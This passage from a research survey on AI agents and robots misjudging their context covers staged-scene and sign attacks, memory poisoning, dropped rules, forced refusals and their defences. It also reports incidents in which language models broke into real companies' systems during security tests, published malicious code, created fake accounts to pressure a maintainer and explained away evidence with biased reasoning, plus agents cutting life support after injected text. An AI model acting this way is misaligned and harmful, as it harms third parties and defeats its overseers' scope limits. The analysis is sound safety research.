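An attacker can also endanger people or property without giving the robot any false information. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who only rearranges objects already in the room, without adding text, changing the instruction or tampering with the camera. For example, if a robot usually starts clearing a desk by removing a certain book, the attacker can put a heavy object on the book so that the same movement makes the object fall.

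The benchmark has 143 scenarios, each in three versions. The usual action completes the task in the safe scene but causes harm in the trap scene. In the third, the "null trap", the objects have moved about as far as in the trap scene, but the dangerous relation is missing. For example, the heavy object stands beside the book. The comparison shows whether robots fail because of the hazard or just because the scene looks unfamiliar.

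Liu and colleagues tested seven models in simulation. Five were action policies, which turn images and usually an instruction into movements, and two were world models, which also predict what will happen next. On average, the seven models completed the task without harm in 85.9% of safe scenes and triggered the hazard in 83.6% of trap scenes. In null-trap scenes, they caused harm at most 1.4% of the time.

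The models identified the right target in every scene but mostly failed to change their actions when a scene contained a trap. In more than 90% of pairs, the first eight actions were identical in the safe and the trap scene. The policy π₀ would have ranked first on a test of ordinary competence, with the highest success rate in safe scenes (95.7%), but it also had the highest rate of triggered traps (92.9%).

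Ten volunteers saw a picture and the instruction for 30 of the scenes and judged whether the action was dangerous. Their balanced accuracy was 95.7%, so the hazards were visible. The action policies, however, had only been asked to do the task, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and robots. Some categories also depend on more than the layout. For instance, a robot that drops a bottle because of a shallow grip has mishandled it as well as misjudged the scene.

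Real robots failed in a similar way. Three of the policies triggered the hazard in 82.4% of 420 trials with trap scenes and in 1.2% of trials with null traps. They were less competent than in simulation, completing 59.0% of safe tasks.

### A guard that predicts consequences

Liu and colleagues also trained a guard, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, to look for such hazards. It receives the current image and the proposed action and predicts whether the action will cause harm. If it predicts harm, it blocks the action, and the robot has to replan. Each check takes about 0.16 seconds.

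| Test | Hazards triggered, without → with guard | Safe tasks completed, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five policies | 83.4% → 7.2% | 87.1% → 82.0% |
| Real robots, three policies | 82.4% → 19.5% | 59.0% → 58.3% |
| New types of scene, three policies | 84.2% → 24.2% | 63.3% → 55.8% |

GPT-5 generated the new scenes in the last row without access to the benchmark's categories or the guard's training data. The guard still prevented most of the harm in these scenes, so it had learned more than how to recognize specific known traps. But it missed about a quarter of the hazards. On real robots, it worked worst when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, and 35% to 50% of those trials still ended in a collision.

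In simulation, the trained guard reduced triggered hazards by 76.3 percentage points, while prompting a model to reason step by step reduced them by only 47.0. These figures do not show how often a robot with a guard finished its task safely in a trap scene, because a robot can also avoid the hazard by stopping before the task is done.

### Misled about the context or unaware that it changed

False signs and rearranged objects can both leave a robot acting under the wrong constraints, but they do so in opposite ways:

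| Attack | True context, c* | Observation, x | Robot's judgement, f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sign | Stays the same | Contains a false message | Changes when it should not |
| Rearranged objects | Becomes dangerous | Shows the scene accurately | Stays the same when it should change |

The action policies in *EnvTrap* have no separate component that labels a scene as dangerous, so f(x) is only implicit in them. The table therefore describes how they behave, and not necessarily what happens inside them.

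An investigator can tell the two failures apart by changing one thing and rerunning the task. If covering the sign makes the robot behave safely, the sign misled it. If the harm disappears only when the heavy object is moved off the book, the robot failed to account for a real change.

Defences that control which text the robot obeys, such as authenticated instructions or a filter for signs, don't protect against the book, because the scene contains no message to reject. The robot has to predict what its action will cause. A cautious rule that allows only actions that are safe in every plausible state helps only if the system includes the falling object among those states.

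Predicting consequences may also help against signs, if the prediction can stop the robot. In the *CHAI* experiment, GPT-4o predicted the collision but then followed the sign anyway. A designer could allow signs to make a robot more cautious but not to override a hazard the robot has detected. That rule would have stopped the vehicle in this experiment. It would not help a drone that failed to notice the people on a roof, and it would let an attacker halt a robot with false warnings.

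The guard may also be vulnerable to this interference because it was built from Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 80.6% of safe scenes in *SAVeS* when an attacker added markers. Its later training might have made it more resistant, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on rearranged objects, without misleading signs or markers.

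## Language models that took real systems for an exercise

The people who run an agent can also give it false information about its situation. In 2026, several language models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests, after their testers mistakenly told them they had no internet access. Although nobody attacked the models, the case is relevant here because each model had a false statement about its context and a good deal of evidence against it. Researchers later edited that evidence and reran the models to see what difference it made.

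### Four incidents in security tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target computer to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models ran without the filters that normally stop them from hacking, as is usual in these tests. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. They were also not told which systems they were allowed to attack.

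A model that mistakes a stranger's computer for part of an exercise makes a permissive error, because it treats a criminal break-in as its assigned task. A policy written only from trusted input, as in Conseca, might well have contained the same mistake, because the false statement was in the operator's own prompt.

| Model | What it did | How it described the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted a user's account | A real company taking part in the exercise |
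| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Lost its target, then broke into an unrelated company's system | A sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, then broke into a third party's system | Machines belonging to the exercise |

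Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Some of what the models did would have made a person suspect that the systems were real. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account, which an exercise would be unlikely to require. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and did not rerun it.

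Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the systems they reached were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that what the models had written did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and partly to recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

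The developer made these findings about its own products. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, does not cover the incidents. It is based only on a risk report that the company wrote in August.

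### Editing the evidence and rerunning the model

In the September assessment, Anthropic relied mainly on reading what the models did and how they explained it. It also used resampling. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change something the model has just seen or thought, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. Unlike reading the model's reasoning or asking it questions, resampling doesn't depend on the model's account of why it acted.

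The table shows how often three of the models continued the attack. The rates aren't comparable between models, because the researchers measured different actions over different numbers of steps.

| Model | Edit | Reruns in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system is on the public internet | 0% |
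| Internal model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100% |
| Internal model | A thought stating that the environment is real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A user's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Resampling has its own weakness, which is that each rerun begins mid-transcript, so the model sees a long record of its earlier actions and may simply continue them. Anthropic is less certain of the resampling results than of what it learned from the models' written reasoning and answers, partly because details of the set-up can affect resampling.

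### Claude Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, and decided to publish the package around action 67. At action 81 it noted that the repository's registration page looked like the real internet. One action later it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, it cited the security certificates, which were genuine but came from issuers it did not recognise, and the systems' clocks, which showed 2026. The date probably looked staged because the model's training data came from earlier years.

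The model could read the evidence correctly outside the run. Anthropic showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly labelled its evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%.

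The researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. The evidence of real effects had grown stronger by then, so the figure should have risen if the model was weighing that evidence fairly.

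Adding signs that the target was real just before the model committed to the plan led it to write that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it continued with its actions about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the system was a live host on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

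### An internal model that stopped once

The internal research model looked more careful. When its target went down, it spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and it ran tests to find out. The certificates matched the genuine ones, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model classed 31% of its evidence as real and 38% as simulated, while separate copies that saw the same items one at a time classed 66% as real. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

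Much later in the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, said the company was out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models respond better. But in later reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes the original stop look more like luck.

The 5.5% figure is more reassuring if the model's decisions are independent. If the model had a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within 13 stretches, or 130 actions. If the same reasoning carries over from one stretch to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

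A thought inserted into the model's reasoning had a much larger effect than the evidence. The model stopped in every rerun when the thought was that the environment was real, and never when the thought was that it was simulated. With a neutral thought it stopped 14% of the time, so inserting text may have some effect of its own, but far too little to explain the difference.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company that seemed to be in scope

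Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time when researchers asked whether it was dealing with a real operating company, and 75% of the time when they asked whether it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the target.

The record showing that the company was an established business made no difference, because the model already believed this. The notice forbidding access cut the rate of continued engagement from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. Attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan the system fell from 21% of reruns to 2%.

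Context in these exercises therefore included both whether a system was real and whether the model had permission to attack it. Opus 4.7 correctly judged whether the system was real but misjudged its own permission to attack. A context classifier that distinguished only "real" from "simulated" would have given the correct label and still left the model with the wrong constraints.

When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission. But it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

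### Did the label cause the act or justify it?

The label c = f(x) is supposed to determine the constraints, which are supposed to determine the action. But an agent that reasons in words may settle on an action first and then produce whatever label makes it acceptable. Correcting the label should change the action if the label caused it, but not if the label was only a justification, in which case the agent may find a different excuse.

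Mythos 5's behaviour fits the second account better. The added evidence changed how it described the situation but not what it did, and it was most willing to admit possible harm right after choosing the harmful plan. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases. In 56%, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated.

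The resampling result is less decisive than it looks, however. With the added evidence, Mythos 5 often wrote that the target might be real. But when researchers asked whether its actions could affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17% of answers, compared with 10% without the added evidence. The evidence may have changed the model's wording more than its judgement. If so, its actions might still have depended on a belief that the evidence didn't change, which would explain why the plain statement worked.

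Such a belief can be reasonable at first. Suppose that 99% of the environments a model encounters are simulated, and that it sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the environment is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, so "simulated" is still the better guess. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 80%, and a third raises it to 99%. Mythos 5 saw far more than three signs, though they were not all independent.

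The same calculation shows why an agent should not simply act on its best guess. An agent that wants to avoid harming strangers should not go ahead when there is a 17% chance that the situation is real. The aircraft controller's rule, which allows only actions that are safe in every plausible state, would have forbidden publication while "real" remained plausible. But if the model uses its own reasoning to judge what is plausible, bias can lead it to rule out "real".

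Another incident gives better evidence that the label can be an excuse. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a security test. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. They also found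 similar problems in models from other developers, though these were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

The internal model's behaviour supports the first account, because it followed the inserted thought almost perfectly in both directions, as one would expect if the label controls the action. But the thought was a strong intervention, since it put the conclusion in the model's own reasoning and left nothing to interpret. When researchers replaced the mixed evidence in the model's deliberation with unambiguous signs that the systems were real, it never attacked them, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. The label determined which target the model would attack, but the model kept looking for one because of the pressure to finish the task.

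Both accounts can also be true of a single run. Mythos 5 may have adopted the simulation story as an excuse, repeated it for hundreds of actions, and ended up relying on it. Anthropic looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity and found some signs of them, but considers this evidence weak because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

### What newer models did in a simulated version

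Because the incidents involved so few runs, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

The two newer models clearly improved on Mythos 5, but not on all earlier models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady trend. The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

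In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. This pattern doesn't establish that the belief caused the harm, because a model rationalizing its actions would produce the same reasoning. The newer models concluded less often that the situation was fake. When they did, they were less likely to do serious harm, so something besides how they classified the situation must also have changed.

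The results are also hard to interpret because the models were right that the environment was a simulation. A model that detected this and behaved recklessly might behave well in reality, or it might only have made a lucky guess. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

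Training probably explains some of the improvement. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some early training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when it was legitimately blocked, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake. A version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

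### Gemini and the kind of test it thinks it is taking

A 2026 study by Google DeepMind of its own model Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the model's behaviour when it suspected a test depended on what kind of test it suspected. It behaved better in runs where it suspected a test of its ethics or a trap, and worse where it suspected a puzzle or a simulation. The second result conflicts with an assumption researchers often make, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

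The researchers ran the model through three sets of invented scenarios. In 400 runs, a task conflicted with ethics. For example, a clinic with incomplete patient records had to pass an audit, and the model could either make up the missing data or let the clinic fail. In 60 runs, the model had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints and could cheat by opening the file containing it. In 100 runs, it could avoid deletion by blackmailing an employee. A second Gemini model read the reasoning and actions, judged whether the conduct was ethical, scored how clearly the reasoning treated the scenario as artificial, and recorded what the tested model thought the scenario was.

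Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in runs where it clearly recognised an artificial scenario as in its runs overall. The averages hid the opposite effects of suspecting a puzzle and suspecting a simulation. A model that thinks it faces a puzzle may assume the forbidden route is the intended solution, as a capture-the-flag player would. The evidence on puzzles is firmer than that on simulations, because Gemini suspected a simulation less often.

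The researchers acknowledge that they showed an association, not a cause. They doubt that Gemini was making excuses, because its actions would fail these tests whatever reasons it gave. This is a good argument that Gemini wasn't deliberately trying to fool the evaluators, but it is weaker against the kind of biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5, where an excuse can help a model carry on with a task even if nobody ever reads it. A better test would be to insert or remove the word "puzzle" in Gemini's reasoning and rerun it, as Anthropic did with its internal model.

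### A life-support agent that noticed the simulation

Newer models have faced a real attack on their understanding of the situation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support for four people in a simulated lunar habitat. The attacker could only add text to a communications feed that the agent had to read. The sensor readings stayed accurate, and the agent could restore the equipment at any time.

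Grok 4.7 referred to its surroundings as a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes before any attack arrived. Its predecessor, Grok 4.6, did so in 6 of 84 episodes with the same instructions. The table shows the results for Grok 4.7 when the same attack text arrived through two channels, with six episodes per channel.

| How the agent's instructions described the channel | Called it a simulation before the attack | Cut life support |
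|---|---|---|
| As the agent's own assignment | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| As messages from peers | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Models recognised the simulation equally often in both conditions, so recognition cannot explain the difference between them, though the authority of the channel can. No shutdowns in six episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, but the difference between the two channels is too large to put down to chance.

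When the attack was placed in the most trusted channel, GPT-6 cut life support in 1 of 33 episodes, compared with 16 of 17 for GPT-5.6. Habdank could not tell whether GPT-6 was more or less inclined than GPT-5.6 to think it was in a simulation, because GPT-5.6 returned no record of its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 never cut life support in 13 episodes across several channels. The attacks had been developed largely against earlier models, mainly Grok, so attacks tailored to the newest models might succeed more often.

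GPT-5.6 cut life support in 16 of those 17 episodes but left it off until the end in only one, typically restoring it after the readings showed the air getting worse. Grok agents reversed a shutdown in only 1 of 36 episodes. Both had access to accurate evidence about the true context, but only GPT-5.6 regularly acted on it.

### Defences that only correct the label

Giving an agent better evidence about its context works as a defence only if the agent acts on that evidence. Mythos 5 mostly did not unless it was told the truth outright, which requires someone who knows the truth. In the four incidents, nobody could correct the models because the testers themselves believed there was no internet connection. Similarly, there may be nobody available to expose an outsider's lie to a personal assistant.

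Boundaries are more reliable when written as instructions than as descriptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write that a model should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If the model does have access, the description misleads it and makes real systems look simulated, while the instruction still applies. The same guidance also advises testers to list what is in and out of scope.

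An instruction can also lose its force as the agent works. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript at different distances from a harmful action:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity undid more than half of the effect, and the runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions. A scope stated once in the opening prompt may therefore have little effect by the end. The system could repeat the scope before each risky action, but nobody has shown that such frequent reminders would keep working.

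Another remedy is to reduce the pressure on the model to adopt the false label. When researchers gave the internal model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it used that option in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. Once it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. Making it easy to quit therefore seems to work best before the agent starts looking for ways around the problem. Anthropic also tells testers to confirm beforehand that every task can be solved.

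Controls outside the model's reasoning don't depend on that reasoning being correct. A sealed network, for example, would have prevented all four incidents. A filter on actions can also help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake about context as the model. The filter in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which the filter was instructed to permit. A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

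Some constraints apply whether or not the situation is real. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent in the habitat study wrote that it did not need to know whether the crew were real, since its readings would be the same either way, and kept them alive. A rule to attack only the systems named in the task would allow a capture-the-flag exercise, which a ban on all hacking would make impossible. The rule applies equally in a simulation and on the real internet, so a model gains nothing by persuading itself that it is in one rather than the other. It might still persuade itself that a real company with the right name was the intended target, as Opus 4.7 did, unless the task identified its targets more specifically than by name.

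## The classes of attack a defence must cover

The seven cases differ in what an attacker can change and in which step between observation and constraint fails. The table lists misleading signs and rearranged objects separately because they need different defences.

| Case | What the attacker can change | What fails | Direction of error | Defence tested | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
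| Game-playing agents | The distance or scene text that decides how much the ethical rules count (untested) | Choice or weighting of policies | Permissive | None against an attacker | – |
| Robots with altered sensor readings | Every reading, by a small amount | Perceived state | Permissive | Adversarial training | 11% to 49% of reward |
| Aircraft controller | The camera image (tested only as worst-case error rates within measured limits) | The set of plausible states omits the true one or leaves no safe action | Both | Shield that keeps every plausible state | Plane stuck in 85.5% of runs at 99.5% confidence |
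| Personal assistant | One message about the situation | Judgement of what the task requires it to share | Permissive | Selecting the data before the third party speaks | About 10 points of utility with Gemini Ultra, under 1 with GPT-4 |
| Document release and incident response | Text in the reference collection | Interpretation of a code | Both | Refusing decisions that depend on one low-trust source | 4 of 60 correct decisions withheld without an attack, 10 of 59 with one |
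| Robots and signs | Text or markers in the camera's view | Safety judgement changes when it should not | Both | Checking how reliable each sign is | Under 5% of helpful signs lost |
| Robots and rearranged objects | Position of objects | Safety judgement stays the same when it should change | Permissive | Guard that predicts consequences | 5 points fewer safe tasks completed in simulation |
| Security tests | Nothing: the testers' own statement was false | Interpretation of evidence about reality and permission | Permissive | Reminders of the permitted scope | Not measured, and the effect faded within three turns |

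The table lists the defences' drawbacks in different units, so it cannot be used to rank them. Five of the eight rows record only permissive errors, partly because most researchers looked only for those.

### Four classes from the cases

The rows reduce to four classes of attack, which differ in how the observation x relates to the true context c*.

In a bounded perturbation, the attacker changes a genuine observation by no more than some limit ε, while c* stays the same. The sensor attacks are examples, as small changes to the aircraft's camera image would be. Because the change is limited, the designer can make the classifier less sensitive to such changes, and can sometimes prove that no change within ε alters the label.

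A false claim about the situation has no such limit. Examples include a third party's misdescription of a conversation to an assistant and the text of a misleading sign. The claim may match, word for word, what an honest person would say. The defence with the best results fixes the context from trusted input before the claim arrives. This defence would not have helped in the security tests, where the testers made the false claim.

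An agent can check a claim against other records unless the attacker has corrupted those too. The false reference documents corrupted the definitions an agent needed. A defence against this kind of attack has to establish where each record came from or whether the decision depends on a single doubtful source.

In a staged scene, the attacker changes c* itself, and the observation shows the change accurately. Checking sources doesn't help, so the agent has to predict what its usual action will do in the new arrangement.

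One attacker can combine these classes. A visitor might falsely report that a resident has collapsed and also edit the appointment list that would have contradicted the report. Distinguishing the classes is still useful because a defence against one often does nothing against another. For example, a certificate for sensor changes up to ε gives no protection against a lying visitor.

All four classes act on what the agent observes when it decides. An attacker can also corrupt what the agent learned earlier, exploit the moment it switches constraints, or cause it to lose a constraint it had selected correctly.

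### Corrupted training

An agent that learns its norms from people can learn bad ones. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) tested an early defence in a program that stored each norm as a behaviour, a context and an evaluation, such as "impermissible". The program normally judged behaviour by weighing what people told it. Olson and Forbus added five axioms that no testimony could override: bans on harm, unfairness, hindering freedom and blocking access to resources, and a duty to help. If someone taught the program that kicking a dog was good, it could still infer from its background knowledge that kicking a dog is harmful, and forbid it.

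The program was trained on an "Inverted World", in which every moral and social judgement was reversed. It got all 34 moral questions wrong without axioms, but 28 right with them. With the axioms, it still adopted 74 of the 75 reversed social conventions, so they hardly interfered with harmless learning. The exception was talking back to a teacher, which the program linked to harm.

The axioms protected all 27 judgements that rested on prohibitions but only one of the seven that rested on the duty to help. This follows from the logic. If every act of type y is also an act of type x, then

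x is forbidden ⇒ y is forbidden

y is obligatory ⇒ x is obligatory

A ban on harm covers kicking, because every kick is a harm. But a general duty to help does not make any particular kind of help obligatory, so the program could not reject the lesson not to help an injured person. This is a serious gap for the care robot, whose most important emergency rule is a duty to summon help.

The test also favoured the defence somewhat. Olson and Forbus added missing moral concepts to the knowledge base by hand, and where earlier studies disagreed about whether a norm was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted their axioms. The program needs accurate facts, so an attacker who removed the fact that kicking causes harm could presumably evade the ban without changing it.

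### Corrupted memory

Many current agents store notes from past sessions and consult them later, so an attacker can corrupt an agent's rules without retraining it. *MemForm* (2026) gives an example of an agent that condenses records of past incidents into a rule. The correct rule is to restart a failing service only if the new release is confirmed to have no live customer traffic, and otherwise to return to the previous release. The poisoned selection of records produces a rule to restart the service whenever a health check fails, so the agent no longer checks the context.

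*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a defence with a mathematical guarantee and tests it on an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. The attacker plants false policies in the assistant's memory. In the first part of the defence, the server cryptographically signs every entry that arrives through the normal route, and the assistant ignores unsigned entries. This cut the success rate of unsigned attacks from 93–100% to zero. Filters that looked for suspicious content failed in all 15 scenarios when the false policy was fluently written.

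A signature doesn't stop a dishonest employee, because the server signs that employee's entries like everyone else's. The second part therefore limits the influence of any single entry. The system retrieves 20 relevant entries, draws five of them at random, and produces an answer. It does this five times, has a language model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and returns an answer with the most common label.

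With one false entry among the 20, a draw of five includes it with probability 5/20, or 0.25. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack should therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time, even if the assistant treats the false entry as true whenever it receives it. In 450 trials, it succeeded 8.0% of the time. The whole defence lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

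The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds false entries. The bound is 40% for two and 68% for three. When the memory held only ten genuine entries, three false ones succeeded 92.7% of the time. The designer therefore has to limit how many entries one person can contribute on a subject, which the signatures make possible.

When the vote has three possible labels, "malicious" can tie for first place with two votes out of five, so the bound holds only if the system breaks ties against that label. The vote also needs a model that can recognise a malicious answer, and a company with a reliable one could discard those answers without a vote.

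### Attacks on the moment of switching

A system that changes its constraints with the context has to decide how quickly to change them. An attacker can make the context seem to alternate, so that the system keeps switching and its constraints are often out of date. The attacker can also act in the short gap after the system decides to switch and before the new constraints take effect.

*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studies both attacks on a controller that protects a computer network. The rules concern network security rather than ethics, but the switching problem is the same. A planner, which may be a language model, proposes actions such as isolating a device or slowing its traffic. A separate program called the governor checks each proposal. One check is a cooldown, which rejects a second change to the same part of the network within half a second of the first.

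In the switching test, a program sent the governor 300 requests at twice the permitted rate. The cooldown rejected 149 of them, about as many as expected, since every second request arrives too early. The result confirms that the limit works, but the cooldown does not check whether the requests it accepts are justified, so an attacker can still force up to two changes a second.

A new policy took effect after an average of 2.6 milliseconds, during which an average of 1,279 bytes got through. Ahmad and colleagues describe this attack as only partly contained. A robot would move very little in that time, but a language model may need seconds to judge a scene, and the old constraints presumably apply until it does.

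A longer cooldown makes repeated switching harder but also delays the response to a real change. An attacker could exploit this delay by triggering a harmless switch just before an emergency, so that the cooldown blocks the switch the emergency requires. The experiments did not cover this attack. A designer could reduce the danger by exempting urgent duties, so that the care robot may call for help at any time but must wait before it relaxes its privacy rules again.

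The governor also rejects any proposal to restrict the traffic that carries protected alarms, regardless of timing. It did so ten times with each of two planners during the test of the gap. The test network had only one enforcement computer and three devices, so it is unclear how well several governors would coordinate their cooldowns.

### Constraints that drop out of the working text

A language model acts on a limited amount of text, which other software assembles from instructions, earlier messages and documents. The system may judge the context correctly and select the right constraint set K(c*), but then omit some of those constraints from the text. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this a failure of policy-carriage integrity. An agent has this property if every applicable rule is present when the model acts, permits nothing that the original rule forbids, and still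 refers to the right people, objects and conditions.

In one example, an agent is forbidden to delete release files unless a check has succeeded. As logs and comments accumulate, the software may drop the rule to make room, or shorten it to something like "clean up files when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbids. The rule may also survive but come to refer to the wrong files. An outsider can make these failures more likely by sending a lot of text, even if it contains no false statements or malicious instructions.

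Santos-Grueiro tested this by replaying recorded work from two agent systems, AutoGen and OpenHands, at different levels of pressure, defined as the amount of other text divided by the space left for it. At a pressure of 1, the text just fits. The table shows how often the rule survived.

| System and storage of the rule | Pressure 0.5 | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, protected place | 100% | 100% | 100% |
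| AutoGen, history with a message buffer | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| AutoGen, history with a token limit | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoGen, history that keeps the start and end | 43% | 15% | 0% |
| OpenHands, history with old messages removed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenHands, history with summaries | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Protected placement is clearly better, but the experiment doesn't show how often agents lose rules in practice. The pressure in the original recordings never exceeded 0.11, and Santos-Grueiro moved the rule into the ordinary history as a test.

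In the one test that measured behaviour, five models proposed no unsafe actions in 90 runs, including the 20 in which the rule was missing or damaged. But finding no unsafe proposals in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rule in every run, so the models may have inferred it.

Protected placement also needs a check that all the applicable rules fit. In a separate test with 48 overloaded cases, software that copied in as many applicable rules as it could called the model with an incomplete set 25 times. When the software first checked that the whole set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of calling the model. Santos-Grueiro also recommends using ordinary code to check each proposed action against the rules. This is sensible because a rule can be present and still have little effect, as the fading scope reminders in the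 security tests showed.

### Forced restrictive errors

An agent that stops when something is wrong avoids many permissive errors, but this also gives an attacker a way to stop it. The attacker may want to deny people a service or prevent the agent from carrying out a duty.

Refusals are easy to provoke in some models. On the new benchmark by Hinojosa and colleagues, misleading markers raised Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate on safe scenes from 21.7% to 96.7%. Its refusal rate on unsafe scenes also rose, from 78.3% to 98.3%, so a test that used only unsafe scenes would have made the attack look like an improvement.

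Defences can have the same effect. The source-exclusion rule that Wu and colleagues tested withheld more correct decisions during an attack than without one, so an attacker who wanted to delay the incident team would have benefited from planting the documents.

The network governor has a similar weakness. It limits how drastic an action may be to the larger of 1 and

4 × s × c(u)

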